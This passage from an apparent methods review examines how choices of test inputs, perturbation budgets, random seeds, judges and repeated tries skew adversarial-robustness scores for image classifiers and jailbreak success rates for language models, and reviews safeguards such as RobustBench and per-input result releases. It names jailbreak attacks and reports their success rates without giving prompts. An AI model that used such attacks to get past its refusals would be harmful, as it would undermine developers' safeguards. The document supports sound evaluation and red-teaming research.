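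The shape of the distribution also changed. The log-normal curve fitted the distribution for the test images on both original MNIST networks in this experiment, but on none of their four retrained versions. For one traffic-sign network, it fitted only after adversarial training. Nobody has explained either pattern, so it is not safe to assume that a curve that fits one network will fit another.

Verification also became much harder. For a traffic-sign network with 8.4 million parameters, trained with PGD, errors or timeouts widened the range of possible robustness values on 85% of test images. The recorded values averaged 0.015 and the gap up to the smallest known adversarial example averaged 0.029, so the true average could lie between 0.015 and 0.044. For a CIFAR-10 network trained the same way, the verifier could not resolve any queries on 62% of the images.

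The researchers dropped the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis rather than replace those images with ones that the verifier could handle. Replacing them would have been outcome-based selection, because images would have been chosen according to whether the verifier succeeded, and this would have biased the results towards images that are easy to verify.

### Choosing the budget

Once each input has a critical ε, robust accuracy at every budget follows. Write $\varepsilon_i^*$ for the critical ε of input $i$, and set it to zero if the model already gets that input wrong. For any budget ε above zero, the robust accuracy that a perfect attack would measure is

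$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } \varepsilon_i^* \ge \varepsilon}{N}$$

Plotting this against the budget ε gives a robustness curve, which starts near clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A published robust accuracy is the height of the curve at one value of ε. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) states the same relation for inputs that the model initially gets right.

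Two curves can cross. In the per-class study, Bosman and colleagues give these robust accuracies for two of their networks:

| Budget | mnist-net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.040 | 40.4% | 71.9% |

The first network has few very fragile or very sturdy images, while the second has a wider spread. At a small budget, only the most fragile images fail, and the two networks score about the same. At the larger budget, most of the first network's images fail, but many of the second's do not. With only 100 training images, the larger study measured scores of 49% for the first network and 66% for the second at a budget of 0.040, so the second still led, but by about half as much.

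Choosing a budget therefore works much like choosing inputs. Suppose an image has a critical ε of 0.03 on one network and 0.05 on another. It is discordant only for budgets above 0.03 and up to 0.05, and at any other budget it doesn't affect the difference between the networks' scores. The comparison depends on a different group of images at each budget. Choosing a budget allows less freedom than choosing images one by one, because it only selects a point on two fixed curves. But the selection is harder to notice, because every image stays in the test set.

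*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) points out that the choice of budget changed which of two models scored better. One was a network by Madry and colleagues, then the best-known defence, and the other was Schott and colleagues' own Binary ABS, which rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Madry and colleagues' network scored better at a budget of 0.30, but Binary ABS would have scored better at 0.35. Rounding is a plausible reason, since most pixels in these images are almost fully black or white and a change of 0.35 is still too small to push them past the halfway point. Madry and colleagues had trained their network for changes of up to 0.30. The usual budget of 0.30 put Schott and colleagues' own model at a disadvantage, so the result shows sensitivity to the budget rather than anyone exploiting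 it.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five used a handful of budgets, and only five examined the whole range.

They also attacked small CIFAR-10 networks from four kinds of robust training with PGD, on the full test set. Converted from error rates, their results are:

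| Budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin training with adversarial training | Margin training for two distance measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget, third at the middle one and last at the largest. All three budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use. The one-point gap at the bottom could disappear under a stronger attack, but the fall from a 5-point lead over the robust-loss network to a 19-point deficit is too large to attribute to a weak attack.

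Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, one can construct data and two classifiers so that the first is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other. Testing a few more budgets therefore can't rule out a reversal somewhere between them. Because the proof uses constructed data, it doesn't show how often robustness curves on real data cross that many times.

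A network can also be trained for a specific budget. For two of the networks the researchers examined, one for digits and one for pictures of clothing, the curve changed slope near the budget used in training. One possible reason is that training made many images robust to changes just above that budget, but not to larger ones. Such a network would score well at the official budget and much worse slightly above it.

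Kielhöfer and colleagues propose reporting the robustness margin instead. The evaluator fixes an acceptable share of failures, such as 5%, and reports the largest budget at which 95% of the initially correct inputs are still provably robust. They find that telling two networks apart this way takes about 200 inputs, or 100 if the evaluator assumes a log-normal curve. By this measure, mnist-net and relu_4_1024 are equally robust.

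That verdict doesn't reflect the gap of more than 30 points at a budget of 0.040. The evaluator still picks one point on the curve by choosing a failure rate, and Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that another rate could change the order. The margin is also sensitive to missing inputs, because it depends on the most fragile ones. With the log-normal curve for relu_9_200, dropping the most fragile 5% of images would raise the margin by about a fifth. The log-normal assumption is riskiest for adversarially trained networks, which often don't fit that curve.

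### Ten seeds and the first 100 inputs

The choice of budget also matters for the differences between random seeds that Le and Cao measured. These are their results at each budget for ten networks per dataset, verified on the first 100 test inputs:

| Dataset | Budget | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between the two halves of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
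| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

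For digits, the standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 points for certified robustness and 0.057 points for clean accuracy. This comparison overstates the contrast because Le and Cao stopped training each network as soon as its test accuracy reached a threshold, which was 99.4% for digits. The stopping rule made accuracy almost equal across seeds, and no similar rule kept certified robustness equal.

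Small shifts also change the score more where the curve is steep. Between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, mean certified robustness for digits falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in budget. A seed that shifted its network's curve by 0.001 would therefore change the score at 0.007 by about 30 points. Le and Cao chose budgets over which the mean falls from high to low, where small shifts have the largest effect.

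Unfinished proofs may explain some of the variation. Le and Cao gave the verifier five minutes per input and counted only completed proofs, without separating timeouts from inputs with real adversarial examples. Bosman and colleagues proved an average critical ε of at least 0.138 for an undefended convolutional network (a common type of image classifier) for digits. That is about 20 times the budget at which the verifier could certify only half the digits for Le and Cao's networks. The designs differ, but such a wide gap suggests that some seeds produced networks that were harder to verify and perhaps no easier to attack.

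Le and Cao then compare these standard deviations with improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026. None of the 11 reports a confidence interval. The largest improvement in each paper is between 2.04 and 9.85 points, which is less than the largest standard deviation for the Mars networks, 11.8 points. But the standard deviation is that large at only one of the six budgets. At the other five, it is at most 6.3 points, and five of the 11 improvements exceed that.

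The paper finds a standard deviation of 11.8 to be significantly larger than an improvement of 8.5 points (p = 0.046). But 11.8 is the largest of six standard deviations, so this is another case of keeping the best of several tries, and the result wouldn't be significant after a correction for six tries. The 11 papers also study methods meant to raise certified robustness, while the 20 networks had ordinary training. The missing confidence intervals are a weakness, but the experiment doesn't show that the improvements were luck.

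Some figures in the paper are inconsistent. The discussion of earlier work gives the correlations between halves as 96.3% and 45.5%, while the results tables give minimums of 96.6% for digits and 31.1% for Mars. The 45.5% appears in the table at a budget of 0.0007, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The same discussion rounds the largest standard deviation to 28.8 points instead of 28.9. The table of significance tests pairs a standard deviation of 20.5 with a p-value of about zero, which fits 28.9 better. These discrepancies don't change the conclusions much, and the results tables are the safer source.

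### Whether 50 inputs can show that luck fails to carry over

Le and Cao conclude from the low Mars correlations that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new images. But each half contains only 50 images, and each correlation is calculated from ten networks. With so few networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79, so the true value could be strongly positive or even negative.

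Having only 50 images in each half also lowers the correlation. A network's score on 50 images has a lasting part, which would appear on any images of the same kind, and a chance part, which depends on which 50 are used. The two halves share only the lasting part. At a budget of 0.0006, a correlation of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 5.9 points on all 100 images imply that the lasting differences between seeds have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The chance part on 50 images has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so most of the variation between seeds on each half is due to chance.

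The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how a longer exam would perform, gives the correlation to expect if each half were $k$ times as large:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.31$ and halves of 1,000 images, $k$ is 20 and the expected correlation is about 0.90. This prediction is subject to all the uncertainty in the original 0.31, but it shows that a weak correlation on 50 images is compatible with luck that mostly carries over.

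The size of the differences between seeds also explains the high correlations for digits. Those seeds differ by 20 to 29 points, far more than the chance error from 50 inputs, so both halves were almost certain to rank the networks similarly. The contrast between the two datasets may come mostly from how much the seeds differ, rather than from whether certified robustness carries over to new images. Running the same ten Mars networks on 1,000 test images each would largely show which explanation is right.

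## Choice of prompts in attack tests on language models

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply anyway. To measure resistance to jailbreaks, researchers attack a model on each request in a list of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, the share of requests the model complied with. If the rate counts every request on the list, 100% minus the rate is the nearest equivalent of robust accuracy.

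Unlike an image, a harmful request has no critical ε. Image researchers can set a limit on pixel changes, but *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no agreed, similar measure of how hard a language model is to jailbreak. A model may also refuse a request on one try and comply on the next, because models usually generate text partly at random. Researchers usually rely on an automatic judge to decide whether an answer counts as compliance. The judge may be a simple search for refusal phrases or another language model.

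### Short lists and shorter subsets

Three widely used lists of harmful requests are AdvBench (520 requests), HarmBench (400) and StrongREJECT (313). *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer list of 200. CoCoNot has 3,528 requests, but they include some that not every developer forbids.

Researchers often test only some of the requests in a list because attacks take a lot of computation. One common attack, with default settings, needs 256,000 passes through the model per request. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. In a survey of 37 jailbreak papers, Huang and colleagues list at least seven that used 50 requests from AdvBench, and others that used 64 or 100.

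| Requests tested | Example | 95% margin at a success rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | AdvBench | ±4.3 points |
| 400 | HarmBench | ±4.9 |
| 313 | StrongREJECT | ±5.5 |
| 200 | GuidedBench | ±6.9 |
| 100 | common subset size | ±9.8 |
| 50 | common subset size | ±13.9 |

The margins are calculated with the basic standard error, which assumes that each list is a random sample of harmful requests, though none of them is. Two papers that each used 50 requests may not have used the same 50. One 50-request subset was made by removing duplicates and near-duplicates, but Beyer and colleagues found that many papers barely document how their subsets were chosen. Some researchers deliberately keep the harder requests, and if they judge difficulty by how models respond, they are selecting requests by outcome.

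Huang and colleagues themselves selected requests partly by outcome, requiring that the tested models refuse each of the 180 requests in GuidedBench's core set when nobody is attacking. This resembles dropping images that a classifier already gets wrong, and it makes the success rate easier to interpret, because otherwise some of an attack's apparent success may be ordinary compliance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), Vicuna-7B complied with 24% of 50 unaltered requests when a language model graded its answers, and with 4% and 30% according to two other automatic judges.

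The mix of topics also affects the score. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that, without an attack, models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of requests about violent crime and 20.31% of requests for sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all topics lay between 14.78% and 22.66%. The attacks raised the rate for violent crime by at least 13 points, while the rate for sexual content fell by 2.6 points. A tester could therefore make the same attacks look damaging or harmless by changing the share of each topic. The published rates without an attack are all multiples of 1/192, so they may come from as few as 192 answers per topic, and from fewer distinct requests if several models answered the same ones.

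### Two parts of the error

Suppose an attack succeeds on request $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each try, independently of the other tries. A researcher draws $n$ requests at random from a large pool, tries each one $K$ times and averages the results. The variance of that average is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{requests}} + \frac{V_{\text{tries}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{requests}}$ is the variance of $p_i$ between requests, and $V_{\text{tries}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between tries on the same request. Wang splits the variance into these two terms, and Miller derives the same formula. Increasing $n$ reduces the error from both terms, while increasing $K$ reduces only the error from $V_{\text{tries}}$.

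Take an invented pool in which the attack has a 1% chance of success per try on 90% of requests and a 50% chance on the other 10%. The average is 5.9%. $V_{\text{requests}}$ is 0.0216 and $V_{\text{tries}}$ is 0.0339. For 100 requests drawn at random, the standard errors are:

| Tries per request | From the choice of requests | From repeated sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 points | 1.84 points | 2.36 points |
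| 10 | 1.47 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 50 | 1.47 | 0.26 | 1.49 |
| no limit | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47 |

Going from 10 tries per request to 50 takes 4,000 more answers for 100 requests and hardly changes the combined error. Testing 1,000 requests once each gives a standard error of 0.75 points, about half the 1.58 points from testing 100 requests ten times each. If every try takes the same resources, adding requests always reduces the error more than adding tries per request. But if the claim is only about the 100 requests tested, the error from sampling requests disappears, and repeated tries are the only way to reduce what remains.

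Most evaluators avoid repeated sampling by making the model always choose its most likely next word, so it gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against this because it can turn variance between tries into variance between requests. In his example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and removing the randomness rounds each one to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between requests from 1/12 to 1/4. In the invented pool, the 90% of requests with a 1% chance of success would probably all count as refusals, although an attacker with many tries would succeed on a good share of them.

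Testing two defences on the same requests cancels much of the variance between requests, but not the variance between tries, because the two models' outputs are sampled independently. Repeated tries are therefore more useful in a paired comparison than the table above suggests.

### Success after many tries

Many attacks make several tries per request and count the request as a success if any of them works. If each try on request $i$ succeeds independently with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p_i)^K$. After 50 tries, this is 39% for a request with a 1% chance per try and almost 100% for one with a 50% chance.

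In a list of 100 requests that matches the invented pool, with 90 hard and 10 easy, about 46% will therefore have succeeded at least once after 50 tries each. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 5.9% gives 95%. The formula overestimates whenever requests differ in difficulty, because extra tries add little on requests that have almost certainly succeeded already.

Leaving out the ten easy requests lowers the single-try rate from 5.9% to 1%, but lowers the rate after 50 tries only from 46% to 39%. A subset can therefore give a badly misleading result on one measure and a roughly accurate result on the other.

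Scores also vary noticeably between random subsets when a few easy requests account for most of the successes. A random 50 of these 100 requests would nearly always contain between two and eight of the easy ones. The expected single-try rate would be 3.0% with two easy requests and 8.8% with eight, so one group could report almost three times the rate of another that used the same attack and model.

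Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by sending 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack and collecting 100 answers to each. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% under a check for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%.

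The 50% rate could come from a chance of about 0.7% per try on every request, or from a high chance on half of the requests and none on the rest. The number of successful answers for each request would distinguish these cases.

Errors by the judge also accumulate over tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, then after 50 answers to each request it will record a false success on about 39% of requests, the same result as for the invented requests with a real 1% chance of success. A judge that seems accurate on single answers can therefore be much too inaccurate for a test with many tries.

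### Effects of the judge and the test procedure

Judges can reverse rankings even when the requests stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models with the same 50 requests. These are the average success rates for three of the attacks:

| Attack | Refusal-phrase check | Trained classifier | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
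| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

Translation ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers checked 50 answers from Vicuna, and in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase and no harmful help. When an attack produced several answers to a request, the judges didn't always score the same one, so part of the difference may come from how each procedure picked an answer.

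Changing the number and arrangement of tries also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led DeepInception by 64% to 32% under the graded judge. Nguyen and colleagues then gave DeepInception five answers per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. DeepInception then led by 66% to 16%. Both leads are more than three standard errors for 50 requests, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain them. But the researchers changed two things at once, ran the experiment only once, and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

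Small software details can change the measured success rate by as much as the sampling error from using 100 requests. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on the first 100 requests in HarmBench and varied settings such as numerical precision and the template that formats the conversation. Among reasonable settings that included a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

The choice of judge can also affect whether a difference between models is statistically significant. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. An automatic judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers safe, compared with 78.9% of Claude's (p = 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% of o1's answers safe, compared with 90% of Claude's (p = 0.38). Both tests treat the results as independent samples, even though the models received the same requests.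 A paired test would be more precise, but o1's lead under human review is only about six requests, so it would be significant only if the models' safety ratings differed on almost no other requests.

Huang and colleagues report that attacks with claimed success rates above 90% reach at most about 30% on GuidedBench. Most of that drop comes from replacing the judge rather than the requests. Their judge checks each answer against a list of details that a useful answer would need, and gives partial credit. It gave an attack called SCAV a score of 27.6%, while the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges gave it 80.8% and 88.2% on the same requests.

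*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that, on the unusual answers that attacks produce, leading judges agree with people no better than chance on average. It therefore proposes ReliableBench, a set of requests chosen to make judging more reliable. This could reduce scoring errors, but requests that are easy to judge may also be easier or harder to jailbreak than others, so a score on them may not match the score on a full list.

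### Whether 200 requests are enough

Huang and colleagues defend the size of GuidedBench with a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data. They drew samples of 10 to 200 prompts, with 1,000 samples at each size, and calculated the width of the 95% interval for each attack's success rate. At 200 prompts, the average width was 6.21 points, or about ±3.1.

They say little about how they drew the samples. They presumably allowed repeats, because drawing 200 requests from 200 without replacement would return the same list every time and give a width of zero. They don't say whether they drew whole requests, each with its results on every model, or individual results. Only drawing whole requests estimates the error from choosing 200 requests. They also don't say whether they kept related requests together. If they didn't, the interval may be too narrow, as it was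 for Qiu's maths problems.

Huang and colleagues argue that returns diminish beyond 100 requests. But returns diminish at every sample size, because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so 200 is not a natural stopping point. The width is 6.2 points at 200 requests and should be about 8.8 at 100 and 4.4 at 400.

They also claim more than 90% power, the probability of detecting a real difference, because gaps between attacks "typically exceed 10%". In their own results, 22 of the 45 possible pairs differ by more than 10 points. The nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking are all smaller, from 0.1 to 6.5 points. An interval of 6.21 points implies a standard error of about 1.6 points per score, which gives roughly this power at the usual 5% level:

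| True gap | Separate requests for each method | Same requests, using Wang's typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 99% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 61% | 88% |
| 3 | 27% | 47% |
| 2 | 15% | 24% |

The claim therefore holds for gaps of 10 points but not for most of the gaps between neighbours. Applying it to defences is even less safe, because Huang and colleagues didn't compare them. Their intervals are fairly narrow because most of the success rates are low and the judge gives partial credit. With plain success-or-failure scoring and a rate near 50%, the interval at 200 requests would be about 14 points wide.

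### Results across attack configurations

Most attacks have settings, and researchers can also get a favourable score by choosing which settings to report. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers report the success rate for every configuration they tested, along with the best rate, the mean and the union. The union is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. They tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, chosen to keep the full list's mix of categories.

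| Attack and model | Configurations | Mean | Best | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Every configuration used the same requests, so the difference between the mean and the best comes from the settings and from chance in the answers. The union is harder to interpret because each configuration is also another try, and running a single configuration 36 times would probably succeed on more requests than running it once. Maple and colleagues don't report that comparison, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the variety of settings. Any false successes the judge recorded would also add to the union.

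These results show that the best configuration overall can score lower than others on a chosen subset of requests. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best configuration failed on 19 requests where at least one other succeeded, so it would score 0% on those 19 alone.

### Evidence on rankings and the choice of requests

There is little direct evidence on how rankings change with the choice of requests. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that ranked defences on different subsets of requests while keeping the attack, the judge and the number of tries fixed. Nguyen and colleagues tested every attack on the same 50 requests, so the ranking reversals they report have other causes.

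Some of their rankings are fragile, though. On Vicuna, three attacks had success rates of 34%, 34% and 32% under the graded judge. Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, so replacing a single request could change the order of the attacks.

The published rankings of topics by attack success rate are doubtful evidence. Huang and colleagues give success rates for 15 core topics, and these rise closely with the number of requests in each topic. The rate is about 4% to 7% for topics with four requests and 30% for the one with 27. The topics themselves don't obviously explain this pattern, and a calculation error seems at least as likely as a real difference between them.

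A list can also favour one defence if the defence's developers trained it on the same or similar requests. Beyer and colleagues warn that this inflates measured robustness, but their own experiment gives only indirect support. Using a single harmless request, they measured the probability that several models assigned to a standard opening phrase that many attacks try to produce. Models with extra safety training assigned it an extremely low probability, probably because they had seen similar phrases in training. This suggests that such models could do better against attacks that aim for that phrase than against others, but it doesn't show how much their scores would fall on new requests.

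Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment produced 1,200 results per judge, one for each combination of eight attacks, three models and 50 requests. Without running any new attacks, researchers could draw thousands of subsets of the 50 requests and count how often the order of two attacks changes.

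## Safeguards and what each one prevents

Attacking every input in the test set prevents evaluators from choosing inputs by their results, and it removes sampling error from the score for that set. Evaluators can still get around this safeguard by dropping inputs afterwards, for instance because the attack timed out on them, or by testing on several datasets and publishing only the best result.

The main drawback of full testing is the computing time, so it suits defences that take little compute to attack. For a purifier such as DiffPure, a strong attack on a few hundred random images is usually better.

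### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Nie and colleagues used to check their 512 images, settles most of these choices before a defence arrives. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, fix the budget for each dataset, and everyone faces the same test images:

| Dataset | Test images | Largest change to a pixel value | Entries in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
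| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 8/255 | 63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 8/255 | 14 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 4/255 | 6 |

The two CIFAR rankings use the whole test set. For ImageNet, the benchmark's software uses a fixed list of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. If those images are as representative as a random sample, the score on them estimates the score on all 50,000 to within about 1.3 points.

RobustBench accepts only models that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time they see the same input, and don't run an optimisation for each new input. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and that no automatic attack measures them reliably. They accept that excluding these defences may bias the leaderboard. The rules exclude random purifiers, which are among the defences researchers most often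 test on small subsets, so RobustBench doesn't cover some of the evaluations in which the choice of subset matters most.

To enter, a team must have a public paper and give the organisers its trained model, which it doesn't have to publish. The organisers then run the attack themselves. They also accept scores that a team measured itself with AutoAttack, but they mark these as unverified and may remove them if the team never sends the model.

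AutoAttack consists of two versions of PGD with different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. To save time, each attack runs only on the images that all earlier attacks failed on. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

A standard attack can still be too weak for a particular defence, so the software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack uses less information than those attacks, so it should not find much that they missed. The warning is much less informative on a small subset, because 0.2 points is 20 images out of 10,000 but only one out of 500.

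Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered the score to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered the score to 7.40%. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest score any attack has achieved, and its organisers invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, the lowest known scores were two, one and six images below the AutoAttack scores.

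There is little evidence about the leaderboard's current state. RobustBench's description on the Python Package Index still included the three restrictions and the request for adaptive attacks in a copy from May 2026. A directory of research software lists Croce and colleagues' code with six releases and no changes for 11 months. The undated entry gives the project's age as more than five years, so it is probably from 2025 or later. Work on the code seems to have slowed, though adding entries to the leaderboard may not require changes to the code.

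### Tuning to a fixed list

A fixed public list stops authors from choosing inputs that suit their own defence, if somebody else made the list. It also lets readers compare defences from different papers on the same inputs. The list is free to use, but any error in it affects everyone who uses it, and developers can gradually tune their defences to it.

For example, suppose a team trains 20 versions of a defence that are equally robust in general, and any two versions give different results on 12% of inputs. If the team reports the best of the 20 scores, it will be about 2 points too high on average with a fixed list of 500 inputs, and about 0.5 points too high with a list of 10,000. This happens even though nobody has picked any inputs, and the team may regard it all as ordinary development.

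Running the finished defence on new images of the same kind directly tests whether it was tuned to the test images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their CIFAR-10 models with images from three other collections, including CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers built as a new version of the test set. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original images also tended to have higher robust accuracy on the new ones, so tuning to the test images can't explain most of the large differences on the leaderboard. But a correlation across many models is little help in comparing two entries that are half a point apart.

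Developers can also tune a defence to the attack used to test it. Repeated use of AutoAttack could favour defences that happen to resist its four methods, which is one reason the organisers ask for other attacks. Attacks can likewise become tuned to particular models. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers had tested new attacks so often on two well-known defended models that some might work unusually well on those models.

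### Random draws and outside evaluators

A random draw prevents the author from choosing inputs based on their results if the author commits to the draw before seeing any results. The author records the full list of inputs, the size of the subset and the seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices). Anyone can then repeat the draw and check that it gives the same inputs.

An author who chooses the random seed for selecting test inputs could try 20 seeds and keep the best. Publishing the seed afterwards doesn't prevent this. A dated public record made before the test helps, but the author could still run the test secretly before making the record. It's safer to take the seed from a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a named lottery on a future date, and this takes almost no extra work. The author should also finish the defence before drawing the inputs, since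 otherwise they could tune it on those inputs.

Having an outside evaluator choose the inputs, the budget and the attack prevents more faults than any other safeguard, but it takes a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. In one re-evaluation they mention, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Authors can remove most of that work by releasing their code and trained models.

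RobustML, a website that preceded RobustBench, collected claims about defences and relied on outside volunteers to test them. Croce and colleagues found that volunteers did this too rarely for the site to give a full picture, so RobustBench runs a standard attack on every verified entry.

Teams can get around outside evaluation too. RobustBench's images and attack are public, so a team can run the benchmark privately on many versions of its model and submit the best one. An evaluator could keep the test inputs secret and limit the number of submissions, but readers would then have to trust an evaluation they couldn't repeat.

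### What to publish with a subset score

Readers who know the size of the subset and how it was chosen can calculate a margin of error or recognise that no margin is valid. They also need the denominator of each rate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set unusually detailed rules for this in *PACE*, a paper on protecting AI agents that use software tools. For every rate, they record the number of successes, valid cases, invalid cases and technical failures. If no case was eligible for a measure, they print "N/A" instead of 0%.

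These counts let readers work out how much the missing cases could change the score. Suppose an evaluator runs 400 cases, 20 of them fail for technical reasons, and the defence succeeds on 190 of the remaining 380. The reported score is 50%, but the score on all 400 could be anywhere from 47.5% to 52.5%. Li and colleagues move a result out of their main table if technical failures exceed 5%, so even a score that stays in the table could be off by a few points.

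Li and colleagues treat a defended run as invalid if its record lacks a required call to the defence. This is sensible when a software fault is the cause, but if an attack could make the agent skip the defence, the same rule would remove successful attacks from the score. Publishing the number of invalid cases lets readers see whether it is high.

For comparisons, the paper requires the same case identifiers, model version and text generation settings. It specifies McNemar's exact test with a Holm correction for multiple comparisons, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons at the 5% level, the smallest must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the last at most 0.05, and testing stops at the first one that fails. P-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 would all pass. If the researcher instead multiplied each p-value by three and compared the result with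 0.05, only 0.01 would pass.

Li and colleagues specify these tests but don't claim that any of their printed differences are statistically significant. Their record of how they matched cases is a more useful example. They withdrew an earlier analysis that used the first forty rows of each results file for one benchmark. Two files may list cases in different orders, so the same row may hold different cases. They now match cases by the agent's name, the attack tool and the user's first message.

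When several attacks use the same task, researchers resample by task to avoid understating the margin of error. They draw whole tasks at random with replacement, keep all the results for each task drawn, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. The range covering the middle 95% of these scores is the 95% confidence interval. Suppose there are 50 tasks with four attacks each, the score is 50%, and all four attacks on a task always give the same result. Treating the 200 results as independent would give a margin of ±6.9 points, while resampling tasks would give about ±13.9.

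None of these rules stops an author from choosing favourable cases.

### Releasing the result for every input

Authors can let readers check most of these things by releasing a table with one row per input, giving the input's identifier, whether the model labelled it correctly before the attack, and whether each attack succeeded. For 10,000 images this is a small file. Anyone can then recalculate the score on another subset, count the discordant inputs for two defences, or calculate how much the choice of subset could have changed the result.

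The table is most useful if it covers the full test set. If it covers only the published subset, readers can check the arithmetic but can't tell what happened on the other inputs. The table can also contain errors or invented results, so authors should also release the trained model, which lets others produce the input-by-input results themselves. RobustBench offered more than 80 such models for download in 2021.

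Ozbulak and colleagues released their code, statistics for every image and a list of the fragile images with *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. Someone could also use these to choose a favourable subset for testing a new defence, but readers can look up how many of the chosen images are fragile.

A similar check is to run established defences on the subset and compare their scores with their full-set scores, as Nie and colleagues did. This would catch subsets that are easy for most defences, like those that Tang and colleagues built, but it can miss a subset chosen to favour one defence over another. For example, the invented defences A and B succeed on 60% and 62% of 10,000 inputs. Someone could choose 620 inputs on which both succeed and 380 on which only A does. B would score 62% on these 1,000 inputs, the same as on the full set,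 and A would score 100%. Checking several established defences makes this harder, but someone with input-by-input results for all of them could still look for a subset on which each scores close to its full-set score.

### Taking the worst attack for each input

Evaluators usually run more than one attack, and they can combine the results in two ways. Carlini and colleagues advise them to find the worst result for each input first and average afterwards. Let $r_{i,a}$ be 1 if the model stays correct on input $i$ under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The recommended score is

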